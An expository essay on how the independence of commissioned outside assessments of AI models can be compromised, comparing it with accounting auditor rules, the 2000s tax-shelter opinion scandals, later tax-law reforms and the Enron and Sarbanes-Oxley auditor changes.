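# Independence problems in commissioned third-party assessments of AI systems

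## What makes a paid assessment independent

Several of the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, invite or hire outside organisations to test those models, review safety reports or check security controls. They then cite the results to customers, governments and the public. An assessment is commissioned if the company being examined requested it, paid for it or made it possible by granting access. The company is the developer (or AI lab), and the outside organisation is the assessor. The developer usually picks the assessor, agrees the questions, decides what the assessor may see and has a say in what the assessor may publish.

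The question of how far to trust a paid assessment is much older than AI. Companies have long paid their own auditors, and in the late 1990s American professionals wrote paid opinions that helped promoters sell abusive tax shelters. Much of the vocabulary for describing these problems comes from accountants, who have had the most practice at writing down what can go wrong.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets rules for accountants who vouch for something other than past financial figures. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) requires three parties for every such job: the organisation responsible for what is being assessed, the assessor, and the people who will use the report. The organisation may be one of the users but not the only one. When an AI model is assessed, the report's users are business customers, regulators, insurers and the public, who usually neither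 choose nor pay the assessor. The three-party structure does not require this arrangement, and ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, notes that users can engage the assessor themselves.

Without outside users, the job is what IAASB calls consulting, where the client and the practitioner agree on the scope and the work is generally for the client's benefit alone. AI assessments have features of both assurance and consulting. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to validate safety claims and foster trust, which is the purpose of assurance. Yet in the contract excerpts at the end of the same post, OpenAI calls the assessor a "Supplier" and counts the assessor's work product as OpenAI's confidential information, so the assessor's duties are to the developer even though the public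 reads the result.

### Five kinds of assessment

People use the words for this work loosely. The differences lie in what the assessor promises the reader.

| Kind | What the assessor promises |
|---|---|
| Opinion | As a professional, and on the facts as stated, I believe this position would hold up |
| Audit | I examined the organisation or system against stated criteria, gathered enough evidence and reached a conclusion |
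| Evaluation | I tested this model in this way and it did this (a verdict need not follow) |
| Red-team report | I tried to make the system fail, and these are the failures I found |
| Attestation | This particular claim, or this set of controls, meets stated criteria, and I sign to that |

An audit is the strongest of these promises, but it can offer two levels of assurance. Under IAASB's rules, an accountant who gives "reasonable assurance" states a positive opinion, for instance that a company has complied with a law. An accountant who gives "limited assurance" has done less work and states only that nothing has come up to suggest otherwise. A hurried reader can easily mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance.

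Both strengths need criteria, and the IAASB does not accept vague expectations as criteria. This requirement is hard to meet for AI. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed a full auditing system for the leading developers but conceded that the field had no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria to audit against. Until such criteria exist, what is called an AI audit will often be only an evaluation followed by a conclusion.

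In an attestation, the client usually makes the claim and the assessor checks it, so a developer can obtain a valid attestation of a true but unimportant statement. In red-teaming, a failure that the team finds is solid evidence, but a report of no failures is only as reliable as the team's effort and skill.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

The standard definition comes from the ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025), which divides independence into two components. Independence in fact, which IESBA calls "independence of mind", is a state of mind in which the assessor reaches a conclusion free of influences that impair professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding facts and circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the assessor's integrity, objectivity or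 scepticism had been compromised.

Nobody can inspect an assessor's state of mind, and even the assessor may be unaware of a bias, since IESBA counts unconscious bias among the things that distort judgement. In practice, rules on independence therefore deal mostly with what others can see, such as shareholdings, fees, past jobs and length of service. They can miss an assessor who has no visible ties but still goes easy on a client, and they can wrongly cast doubt on a scrupulous assessor who has several.

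IESBA sorts the dangers into five threats, and each has a ready counterpart in AI.

A self-interest threat exists when a financial or other interest may sway the assessor. The clearest example in AI is a tester who owns shares in the lab. Brundage and colleagues report that many experts on frontier AI hold such equity, and they worry that excluding all of them would leave too few qualified people. They propose barring lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company and requiring everyone else to disclose theirs.

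Self-review means judging one's own earlier work. When OpenAI prepared its open-weight model gpt-oss, it asked outside assessors to criticise its worst-case risk experiments and changed the experiments on their advice. The advice was useful, but if one of those assessors later certified the experiments as adequate, it would partly be judging its own work. ICAEW warns accountants about the same problem when they carry out a "readiness review" before the actual review.

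An advocacy threat arises when an assessor promotes the client's position to the point of losing objectivity. For example, a testing group might pass a model and then appear beside the developer at a legislative hearing to argue that the model needs no further regulation. A familiarity threat arises from a long or close relationship with the client. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer with nearly as much access as an employee, is clearly at risk of it.

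The last is intimidation, which covers actual or perceived pressure, so it can arise even if the developer threatens nobody. Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors must stay on cooperative terms with a developer to get access to its future models, so they may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize that access.

The IESBA code allows accountants to work despite threats to their independence if they reduce each threat to an acceptable level, by removing its cause or applying a safeguard. Otherwise, they must refuse or leave the job. Whether the level is acceptable again depends on what a reasonable and informed outsider would conclude. The code applies to AI assessors who are not accountants only if they or another rule-maker adopt it.

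### Six points of influence

The five threats describe pressures on the assessor. They are less useful for identifying what the client can do, because a client can bias a result without corrupting anyone. It can do so at six points: the choice of assessor, payment, scope, access, facts the assessor takes on trust, and publication.

The independence of a paid assessment depends first on who chooses the assessor. Assessors differ in method, strictness and speciality, so a developer that knows the field can guess what each would find. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) treat the choice of assessor as a basic dividing line, and put outsiders whom the developer selects or pays in a different class from public bodies, publicly appointed auditors and independent academics.

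The crudest way payment can compromise an assessment is through a contingent fee, which depends on the result. IESBA bans such fees for audits, and OpenAI states that it never makes payment depend on an assessment's results. Brundage and colleagues think such a rule is necessary but not enough, because the assessor may still hope for the next contract. IESBA also limits an audit firm's dependence on one client. If a listed company or similar client supplies more than 15% of the firm's total fees for two years running, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review its work before it signs. After five such years, it must normally resign. For other clients, the threshold for considering a review is 30% over five years.

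These limits would be hard to meet in AI. An assessor that worked only for leading developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15%, and there are not many more than seven leading developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher, or that assessors take on other kinds of client.

An assessment's scope determines which questions the assessor asks. Brundage and colleagues report that assessments using non-public information have mostly covered models' capabilities and tendencies, chiefly in relation to biological, chemical and nuclear risks, cyberattacks and deception. They knew of no explicit outside assessment of a leading developer's safety culture. If a company has excellent test results but its management overrides its safety staff, an assessment with a narrow scope will reveal only the test results.

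Access is harder to judge from outside. By default, OpenAI gives assessors models that it intends for the public or for production. It grants deeper access where it thinks the evaluation needs it, such as versions without the usual refusals or the model's written reasoning. Assessors who get less access than they need have two bad options, according to Buck, who writes on the forum LessWrong and works at the AI safety organisation Redwood. If they make their best guess about whatever a developer withholds, a developer with something bad to hide does better by hiding it. Marking the developer down for secrecy instead lets insiders who know the facts dismiss the score. The ratings site AI Lab Watch lost credibility with some Google DeepMind staff by scoring Google poorly on security for disclosing little. Under IAASB standards, an accountant who can't get necessary evidence because of a party's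 restriction may not give a clean conclusion, and must qualify it, decline to conclude or consider withdrawing.

Even an assessor with generous access takes much on trust. IAASB lets accountants accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them. In AI, the facts taken on trust may include how the developer trained the model, or whether the version under test is the one customers will use. Buck separates "fact generation", such as running a test, from "evidence analysis", which means judging what a body of facts shows, and suspects that outsiders will generate only a small share of the facts that matter most. If so, the typical outside review will consist of careful reasoning about the company's own numbers. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor takes for granted. The auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest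 level, and Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

Finally, a developer can have strong control over what an assessor publishes. OpenAI reviews and approves assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In one of its contract excerpts, "Confidential Information" includes the outputs of unreleased models and anything the assessor discovers by using them. Another excerpt exempts non-commercial research on publicly released versions. Some review is reasonable, since a report on biological weapons may contain information that should not be published, but readers cannot tell whether a cut was made for safety or to spare the developer embarrassment.

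### Opinion shopping with honest assessors

Independence suffers most when the client controls both the choice of assessor and the publication of results. The client can then go opinion shopping, which means asking several assessors, or picking a lenient one, and showing only the favourable result. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect.

Suppose that 300 out of every 1,000 AI systems are unsafe, and that an assessor passes 95% of the safe systems and 20% of the unsafe ones. If each developer asks one assessor, 665 safe systems and 60 unsafe ones pass. The chance that a system is unsafe therefore falls from 30% before the assessment to about 8% (60 in 725) once it has passed.

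Now each developer asks three such assessors, whose errors are independent of one another, and publishes only passes. An unsafe system fails all three with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so 48.8% of unsafe systems, about 146 of them, get at least one pass. So do practically all of the 700 safe ones. The chance that a system with a published pass is unsafe is now 146 in 846, or about 17%. The assessors are as honest and accurate as before, and the chance has changed only because developers select which results to publish. With ten assessors it reaches 28%, close to the 30% of all systems that are unsafe, so a published pass gives the reader almost no information.

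The extra assessments would have been informative if the developer had published all three results. Three passes would have cut the risk that the system was unsafe to about 0.4%, while one pass and two failures would have meant a 96% chance that it was unsafe. Readers lose this information when the developer withholds the failures.

Shopping for opinions works best when assessors' errors are independent. If all three assessors ran the same test and made the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 8%. Real assessors presumably fall somewhere in between. None of this is evidence that AI developers shop for opinions, but readers would struggle to find out if they did. Brundage and colleagues note that developers and evaluators work under confidential, individually negotiated contracts, and sometimes do not disclose who the evaluator was.

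### Why the client goes on paying

The IESBA code states that fees paid by the client create a self-interest threat and may create an intimidation threat, but also that users of financial statements generally recognise and accept the practice. It is less clear whether users of AI assessments accept it, since most have never been asked.

Developers have fairly good reasons to keep paying for assessments of their own systems. Unless the law compels access, nobody can examine an unreleased model without the developer's agreement, so the developer can set terms. The developer also gets much of the benefit. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, says that outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims and supply expertise that a developer lacks. A favourable report may also help to win customers.

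Often nobody but the developer will pay for an assessment, because the public benefit is large but spread across many people, and a customer who paid to test a widely used model would be paying on behalf of all the others. Charities have covered part of the cost, but an article in Tech Policy Press calls their support unpredictable and insufficient and proposes that developers pay into a common fund. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators' pools, business users and an industry levy as other possible payers. They recommend none of them yet because the evidence is limited, though experiments in other industries have tested a few such arrangements. Governments can assess systems themselves, but Stein and colleagues warn that the most independent assessors may be slower and less flexible than private ones.

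OpenAI says it offers to pay all its assessors. Some decline the money, but they still need OpenAI to give them access to the model. Redwood is less dependent on developers. Buck writes that losing its official relationships with them would be disappointing but wouldn't threaten Redwood's existence.

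## How the rules for tax opinions changed, 2004 onward

An American taxpayer who pays too little tax can owe a penalty as well as the missing tax. The taxpayer can generally avoid the penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith, and an opinion letter from a lawyer or accountant is good evidence of both. In the late 1990s, this protection made paid opinions useful for selling abusive tax shelters, which were chains of transactions that produced a large loss on paper but little or no real loss. The firms that wrote the opinions often sold the shelters too.

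From 2004, the authorities acted against this arrangement in several ways. Prosecutors pursued the firms and the people who had signed the opinions. Congress changed which opinions a taxpayer could rely on, and the Treasury Department tried to make advisers write better ones.

### The firms and the signers

KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, admitted to criminal tax fraud in August 2005. According to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005), the fraud generated at least $11 billion in phony losses and cost the country at least $2.5 billion in tax. KPMG agreed to pay $456 million: $128 million for its fees on four tax shelters, a $100 million fine for failing to register them, and $228 million to make up for taxes that the IRS could no longer collect because KPMG had held back documents until the legal deadline passed.

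KPMG admitted that its opinion letters were false in numerous respects. For example, they said clients were investing to diversify their portfolios when the clients wanted a tax loss. According to the charges, the conspirators also hid from the IRS that the opinions came from firms that had helped design and market the shelters. The IRS said the letters would have been worthless if it had known this. On that view, the firms' stake in the sale was enough to discredit the opinions, regardless of their contents.

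KPMG avoided a conviction through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge and later drop it if the company keeps its promises. Michel and Thorn (2006), in *Deferred Prosecution Agreements*, note that several of the terms went beyond what the law required of other firms. KPMG had to stop selling pre-packaged tax products, close its practice for wealthy individuals and, with some exceptions, charge by the hour. On tax returns involving the most suspect transactions, it could take only positions that "should" prevail, a much stricter standard than the "realistic possibility" of success that the law then normally required.

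Under the agreement, the government also appointed Richard Breeden, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, to monitor the firm for three years. Breeden could interview anyone at KPMG, and the firm had to adopt his recommendations unless prosecutors accepted its objections. Companies generally pay for such monitors themselves, as Michel and Thorn explain. A monitor is therefore also an assessor paid by the client, but the client has little control over the monitor's appointment or powers. Prosecutors dropped the charge in January 2007 because KPMG had complied with the agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG*.

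In March 2007 Jenkens & Gilchrist, a law firm that once had more than 600 lawyers, admitted to developing and marketing fraudulent tax shelters and issuing fraudulent opinions, and announced that it would close. It also accepted a $76 million penalty, which the IRS (2007) announced the same day. About two-thirds of its lawyers had already left as investigations and civil suits mounted (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *U.S. Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement with Jenkens & Gilchrist*, 2007).

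Sidley Austin, another large law firm, paid a $39.4 million penalty in May 2007, and prosecutors decided not to charge it. The case mainly concerned Raymond Ruble, a tax partner who had joined through a 2001 merger with Brown & Wood. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Manhattan United States Attorney Announces Decision Not to Prosecute Sidley Austin LLP*, 2007), Sidley had agreed to the merger on the condition that Ruble stop writing opinions for mass-marketed shelters, but the merged firm then allowed a few that he claimed to have promised already. The firm's rules required every tax opinion to have a second signer from the other side of the merger and a copy in a firm database. These checks depended on the lawyer under review to submit his own work, and Ruble ignored both rules and misreported the number of opinions.

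Prosecutors had more success against firms than against individuals. By October 2005 they had charged 19 people in the KPMG case, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment of 19 Individuals Filed in KPMG Criminal Tax Fraud Case* (2005). In December 2008 a jury convicted Ruble and two former KPMG tax professionals, John Larson and Robert Pfaff, of tax evasion through a shelter called BLIPS. The jury acquitted Larson and Pfaff of conspiracy, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. Larson received 121 months in prison and a $6 million fine, Pfaff received 97 months and a $3 million fine, and Ruble received 78 months, according to *Three Defendants in Tax Shelter Fraud Trial Sentenced to Prison* (2009), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

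Thirteen other defendants never stood trial because of government pressure over their legal fees, which was unrelated to the shelters. A 2003 Justice Department policy allowed prosecutors to count it against a company if it paid the legal fees of employees they thought culpable. After prosecutors raised this with KPMG's lawyers, KPMG, which had usually paid such fees, capped them at $400,000 per person, made them conditional on cooperation with the government and stopped paying them on indictment. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held in *United States v. Stein* (2008) that KPMG had acted under the government's "overwhelming influence", that the government had therefore violated the defendants' right to counsel, and that only dismissal could remedy the violation. The Justice Department was revising its policy on corporate prosecutions at about the same time, according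 to *Second Circuit Rules Against DOJ in KPMG Prosecution* (2008), a memo to clients from the law firm Wachtell Lipton.

The Jenkens case took even longer. A judge threw out three convictions from 2011 after finding that a juror had lied about her background, according to Financial Advisor's *Record $8 Billion Tax Fraud Gets Ex-Lawyer 15-Year Sentence*. One of the three defendants was Paul Daugerdas, a Jenkens tax lawyer. Prosecutors won a second conviction against him, and in June 2014 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Daugerdas had personally received more than $95 million in fees, according to *Former Jenkens & Gilchrist Attorney Sentenced In Manhattan Federal Court*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The case showed that people who sold opinions could go to prison, but that it might take more than a decade to put them there.

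### Which opinions count

The prosecutions dealt with old tax opinions, while the American Jobs Creation Act of October 2004 changed what new ones could do. The Act relies on the concept of reportable transactions, deals that taxpayers must disclose to the IRS because they may involve tax avoidance. These include listed transactions, which the IRS has publicly identified as tax avoidance.

The U.S. Code also requires each "material adviser" to file a return that identifies the reportable transaction and describes its potential tax benefits. A material adviser is, roughly, someone who advises on such a transaction for more than a minimum fee. CCBJ's *How Many Tax Opinions Will You Need* puts that minimum at between $10,000 and $250,000, depending on the deal and the investors. These returns let the IRS learn of a shelter from the people selling it, instead of having to find it on a client's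 tax return.

The Act also created a penalty for listed transactions, and for other reportable ones with a significant purpose of avoiding tax. The U.S. Code sets it at 20% of the understated tax, or 30% if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction. Suppose a client claimed a false loss of $20 million in 2005, when the top income tax rate was 35%. The understatement would be $7 million, so the penalty would be $1.4 million with disclosure and $2.1 million without.

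Taxpayers have no defence against the 30% penalty. They can avoid the 20% penalty if they meet three conditions in *26 U.S.C. § 6664* (reproduced by OpenJurist). They must have disclosed the relevant facts, had "substantial authority" for their position, and reasonably believed that the position was more likely than not correct. That belief must concern only the merits, not the chance that the IRS will fail to audit the return or will settle the dispute.

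An opinion letter is the natural way to prove such a belief, but the Act disqualifies opinions from certain advisers. It excludes any material adviser who helped to organise, manage, promote or sell the transaction, or who is related to someone who did. It also excludes any adviser whom a material adviser pays, directly or indirectly, for work on the transaction, and any adviser whose fee depends on the tax benefits being upheld. The Treasury can add other disqualifying financial interests by regulation. An opinion from an adviser with none of these ties is still disqualified if it is based on unreasonable assumptions, relies unreasonably on what the client or others say, or leaves out relevant facts.

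### A BLIPS opinion under the 2004 test

KPMG sold BLIPS before the Act, but its opinion is a good test case. Suppose a client had bought the shelter in 2005 and relied on that opinion for protection.

An opinion letter can protect a client from penalties only if the client has disclosed the deal. KPMG admitted to fraudulently concealing shelter losses on tax returns. A return that concealed losses this way would bring the 30% penalty, however good the letter was.

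Even if the client does disclose, they can't rely on KPMG's letter. KPMG designed and marketed BLIPS and earned large fees from it, so it would be a material adviser that took part in organising and selling the transaction. The IRS does not have to show that anything in the letter is wrong.

It is less clear whether KPMG's fee was contingent in the Act's sense. The charges describe fees set as a percentage of the tax loss that the client wanted, which gives the adviser a reason to favour larger losses. But such a fee may not be contingent if the client owes it whether or not the loss survives a challenge. The IRS's *Temporary rules under section 6662A and sections 6662 and 6664, as amended* (2005) treat a fee as contingent if the client can get some of it back when the tax benefits fail, or if its amount depends on the client realising them.

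The client may also have a letter from an outside lawyer who only wrote the opinion. The IRS does not count this lawyer as a participant in the deal. The lawyer may suggest changes to the transaction, but not material ones that help the client obtain the tax benefits. Suggesting those would come close to what accountants call self-review. The letter gives no protection, however, if KPMG pays the lawyer or shares fees with them, or if the two have an understanding, written or oral, that the lawyer will give favourable opinions to clients KPMG refers.

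A lawyer with none of these ties still has to get the facts right. BLIPS depended on loans that prosecutors alleged were shams, and on clients' statements that they were investing for reasons other than tax. KPMG's tax experts had allegedly warned that such statements were not credible. A lawyer who accepted them without checking would probably produce a disqualified opinion, while investigating them would make it hard to write a favourable one.

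So the BLIPS letter fails the test on several counts, but the test works less well on subtler arrangements. Under the IRS guidance, a promoter may recommend a lawyer to clients as long as the two have no agreement about the result. A promoter who knows the field can recommend whoever is most likely to approve the deal, and the lawyer can work out that approving deals brings more referrals, without this being written into any contract.

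### Covered opinions and the email disclaimer

The Treasury's main tool was Circular 230, its rules of conduct for the lawyers, accountants and others who represent taxpayers before the IRS. Advisers who break these rules can be suspended or disbarred. The Treasury's *Regulations Governing Practice Before the Internal Revenue Service* (2004) added detailed standards for "covered opinions", which applied to advice from June 2005. Namorato, a senior official in the IRS office that disciplines advisers, said in an IRS release (2004) that "the playing field for tax advisors has changed".

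According to a later IRS summary, the writer of a covered opinion had to find out all the relevant facts, relate the law to them, evaluate each significant tax issue and reach an overall conclusion. The writer also had to disclose the opinion's limits. If a promoter was going to use the opinion to sell a deal, the writer had to disclose this in the opinion and advise the reader to consult an independent adviser. The writer also had to disclose some relationships with the promoter.

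These demands were sensible for shelter opinions, but the rules applied too broadly. They covered any "reliance opinion", which the text in Tax Notes defines as written advice that at least one significant tax issue would more likely than not be resolved in the taxpayer's favor. An accountant's email about an ordinary deduction could meet that definition. Advisers could also easily keep their advice from counting as a reliance opinion by stating prominently in it that nobody could use it to avoid penalties.

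Advisers put the disclaimer at the bottom of nearly everything they sent, including emails with no tax advice, because working out whether a message needed it could take hours. Kathleen Ferrell, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, said the rules had not produced better advice and "instead we just got a disclaimer on everything" (Freda, 2014, *New Principles Standard in Circular 230 Applauded as Covered Opinion Rules Die*).

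Ferrell and the other practitioners Freda interviewed had an interest in lighter rules, but the Treasury had reached the same view. It explained in the Federal Register (2014) that the rules had increased the burden on advisers and clients without necessarily improving the advice, and it withdrew them on 12 June 2014. The Treasury estimated that ending the required disclosures alone would save at least $5,333,200, or about $53 for each of the 100,000 practitioners it had expected to comply. It did not estimate the larger burden, which was the time advisers spent deciding whether the rules applied.

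A single general standard, section 10.37 of the circular, replaced them and applies to all written tax advice. Advisers must make reasonable assumptions, use reasonable efforts to find the relevant facts, and rely on what other people tell them only where that is reasonable. As Freda reports, they may not take into account the chance that the IRS will never audit the return. But they no longer have to disclose ties to promoters or set out the facts and reasoning in every opinion. Losing the disclosure was a real loss for readers, and the email problem did not make it necessary, because the Treasury could have kept the requirement for opinions that promoters use in marketing. The 2004 Act still disqualifies advisers with such ties, but only where its penalty for reportable transactions is at stake.

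### Penalties that no opinion can lift

In 2010 Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into the tax code. Courts had long used this doctrine to deny tax benefits to transactions without real economic effects. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction now passes only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. If it fails, the taxpayer owes a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction.

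Reasonable cause is no defence to this penalty for transactions entered into after 30 March 2010, whether the taxpayer's opinion came from the promoter or from a scrupulous lawyer. Taxpayers may still want an opinion before such a deal, but mainly to predict whether the tax treatment will hold up. Since they will pay the penalty if the opinion is wrong, they want it to be accurate, whereas a client whom the opinion protects from penalties wants it to be confident.

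The drawback is that a careful taxpayer who consulted an unconflicted expert and received an honest but mistaken answer owes the same penalty as one who shopped for a favourable letter. A lawyer can also still sell an opinion that the doctrine does not apply to a deal, and that opinion may reassure a buyer even though it has no legal force.

The three approaches differ most in what the IRS has to find out. To enforce the covered-opinion rules, it had to read an opinion closely enough to judge whether its assumptions were reasonable. To disqualify a conflicted adviser, it mostly needs to know who paid whom and who designed the deal, and fees and contracts leave records. Under the 2010 law, it does not need to examine the adviser at all. Disqualification seems best where an honest opinion has some value, and removing the opinion's legal effect seems best where almost every favourable opinion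 is suspect. By contrast, proposed safe harbours for certified AI developers would give a paid assessment legal effect that it does not now have.

### Whether shelter sales fell

It is hard to show that any of these rules reduced shelter sales. The charges against KPMG covered 1996 to 2003, and according to the trial evidence, BLIPS was sold mainly between 1998 and 2000. KPMG's best-known shelters had therefore left the market before the 2004 Act, and well before the covered-opinion rules took effect. Investigations, clients' lawsuits and earlier disclosure rules are more likely causes of the decline. The fall in share prices after 2000 may have contributed, because it left fewer people with large gains to shelter.

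After 2004 the causes become even harder to separate. The Act, the new Circular 230 rules and the KPMG agreement all came within a year, while accounting firms were adjusting to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted what they could sell to companies they audited. The IRS was also collecting from past buyers, and by August 2005 it had brought in more than $3.7 billion from one settlement offer, for the family of shelters that included BLIPS. A wealthy person who decided against a shelter in 2006 could have been reacting to any of these events.

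Finley and Stekelberg (2016), in *The Economic Consequences of Tax Service Provider Sanctions*, compared KPMG's audit clients with those of the other three large firms. After the 2005 agreement, KPMG had to meet higher standards than its rivals, and its clients were more likely to stop or reduce buying tax services from it. Among those who continued to buy, there was no evidence of a change in tax avoidance relative to the other firms' clients.

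This is limited evidence against the reforms, because the study covers companies that bought tax services from their auditor. The shelters in the criminal case were sold to rich individuals, and KPMG had to give up that business. The study could also miss a change that affected all four firms equally, such as the 2004 Act. Still, it gives reason not to assume that a firm behaves better after it is punished.

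### Conservation easements: appraisals in place of opinions

A later tax shelter tested the reforms in an unexpected way because it relied more on an appraiser's valuation than on a lawyer's opinion. A landowner can donate to a charity or public body a conservation easement, which permanently restricts development of a piece of land. The owner may then deduct the easement's value, which is usually the land's value before the restriction minus its value after. The value before the restriction depends heavily on what an appraiser thinks someone could have built there.

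In a syndicated version, a promoter puts the land in a partnership and sells shares to investors, who split the deduction. Suppose a promoter buys land for $1 million and investors pay $2.5 million for their shares. The promoter hires an appraiser, who values the land at $10 million as a housing development and $500,000 with the easement. The investors deduct the $9.5 million difference and, at a tax rate of 37%, save about $3.5 million. They gain about $1 million and the promoter makes up to $1.5 million, all of which depends on the appraiser's $10 million valuation.

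The 2004 disqualification rule fits this arrangement badly because it covers the opinions of tax advisers, and an appraiser gives an opinion about land. Appraisals come under a separate part of the same statute, which Congress tightened in 2006. Since then, a taxpayer who grossly overstates the value of donated property has had no reasonable-cause defence. If the overstatement is substantial but not gross, the defence is still available to a taxpayer who had a qualified appraisal and also investigated the value in good faith.

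So Congress had removed the appraisal's protection against penalties for the worst overstatements years before it addressed syndicated easements in particular. The deals continued, most likely because the appraisal had another use. A taxpayer needs one to claim a large deduction for donated land, and the deduction stands unless the IRS finds the return, challenges the value and wins. An investor who thinks this unlikely may accept the risk of a penalty.

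The IRS responded in December 2016 with a notice that made syndicated easements listed transactions. The Tax Court set the notice aside in 2022 because the IRS had not first asked for public comment, and the IRS listed them again in 2024 through a formal regulation. The dispute also affected tax opinions, because the 2004 Act's penalty and disqualification rule depend on whether a transaction is reportable.

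Congress restricted these deals in December 2022, two years after a Senate Finance Committee report on them. A partnership now generally loses its entire deduction if it claims more than two and a half times what the partners have invested in the land. There are exceptions for family partnerships, land held for at least three years and certain historic buildings. According to Counsel Stack, section 605 of the same law added a penalty for deductions disallowed in this way. For contributions made after 29 December 2022, taxpayers cannot use the reasonable-cause defence against that penalty.

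In the invented example, the investors could claim at most $6.25 million, even if all of their $2.5 million counted as investment in the land. Their $9.5 million claim would therefore fail without any argument about the appraisal. The cap can deny a deduction to investors whose land really did rise in value quickly, and it gives promoters a reason to wait three years. But the IRS can apply it using only the partnership's accounts, so the result no longer depends on the appraiser's independence.

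## Auditor independence rules and tests of who should pay, 2002 to 2024

Congress could strip some tax opinions of their legal effect because the tax system can work without them. It could not do the same with company audits, because investors cannot check a company's books themselves and rely on an auditor to do it. The company traditionally chooses and pays that auditor. After this arrangement failed at Enron in 2001, Congress kept it but added rules. Researchers have since tested larger changes, including one that took the choice of auditor away from the client.

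### Arthur Andersen's fees from Enron

Enron, an energy trading company in Texas, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits since 1997. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen had also taken over some of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly reviewing its own work. Enron's chief accounting officer was a former Andersen auditor.

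The audit fee alone gave Andersen a reason to keep Enron happy, although critics focused on the consulting fees. A limit like IESBA's 15% threshold would not have helped, because Enron supplied well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of more than $9 billion. Enron mattered far more to the Houston partners who worked on its audit. The same could happen if a large consultancy tested AI models, because the team doing the testing might depend on a developer's business even if the firm could easily do without it.

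In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

### Shelters bought from the company's own auditor

In *Tax Shelters* (2005), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, examined how many large companies bought tax shelters from their own auditors. GAO matched an IRS database of shelter users and promoters against the auditors of Fortune 500 companies. It counted a company if its auditor had promoted the shelter and had audited the company in at least one year between 1998 and 2003 when the shelter reduced the company's taxes.

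Of the 492 companies checked, 61 had bought tax shelters from their own auditor. They made up more than half of the 114 companies in the database that had bought a shelter from any accounting firm. The 61 companies had used 82 such shelters, with an estimated tax loss of $3.4 billion over many years, including about $1.8 billion from types the IRS considered abusive. In 17 companies, at least one officer or director had bought a personal shelter from the company's auditor.

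All of this was legal at the time, but it created a self-review threat. A company's accounts show the tax it expects to save, and the auditor has to judge whether the saving will hold up if challenged. An auditor that sold the shelter would have to find fault with its own product to question the saving.

GAO warned that the numbers were imprecise. The database named no promoter for about a quarter of the Fortune 500 transactions, which would make the count too low, but some of the reported transactions turned out not to be abusive. GAO also did not test whether the 61 companies had worse audits than others. Auditors' sales to their own clients were a small part of the shelter problem. In all, 207 Fortune 500 companies had used shelters, at an estimated cost of $56 billion. GAO put the tax lost to every shelter in the database at $129 billion, about 18% of it from shelters that accounting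 firms had promoted. Accounting Today's *GAO and IRS supply ammo to PCAOB tax service limits* mistakenly attributed the full $129 billion to accounting firms' shelters.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

By the time GAO reported, Congress had passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which dealt with several of the ties between Andersen and Enron. Auditors may no longer sell their audit clients certain other services, including bookkeeping, the design of accounting systems, valuations and internal auditing. The audit committee, made up of directors from outside management, now hires, pays and oversees the auditor. The lead partner and the reviewing partner must each leave an audit after five years. Under a cooling-off rule, a firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked on its audit for the firm during the previous year.

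Tax advice stayed legal if the audit committee approved it beforehand. All eight companies that GAO studied more closely said they had adopted or tightened policies on this approval in 2002 or 2003. They may have been more careful than most, since GAO had found 23 suitable companies and only these eight agreed to take part.

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine them. Public companies fund most of its work through a compulsory levy, so a company that dislikes an inspection can't withhold the money.

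The PCAOB next addressed tax work, in rules it proposed in December 2004 and adopted in 2005. The rules bar auditors from charging audit clients contingent fees. Auditors also lose their independence if they help plan, or give a favourable opinion on, aggressive tax deals for those clients. As GAO describes the proposal, a deal is aggressive if a tax adviser first suggested it, one of its significant aims is to avoid tax, and it has no more than a 50% chance of being upheld under tax law. Auditors may still prepare a client's tax returns and give ordinary tax advice, but they may not provide tax services to the executives who oversee the client's financial reporting.

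Companies were moving their tax work elsewhere even before these rules took effect. According to *The Changing Role of Auditors in Corporate Tax Planning*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, S&P 500 companies paid their auditors about as much for tax work as for audits in 2001, but only a quarter as much in 2004. Part of the fall in this ratio probably reflects higher audit fees, because the Act gave auditors more to do. Spending on tax services did not generally decline, so companies seem to have taken the work to other firms. This was a success for auditor independence, though it did little to reduce tax planning.

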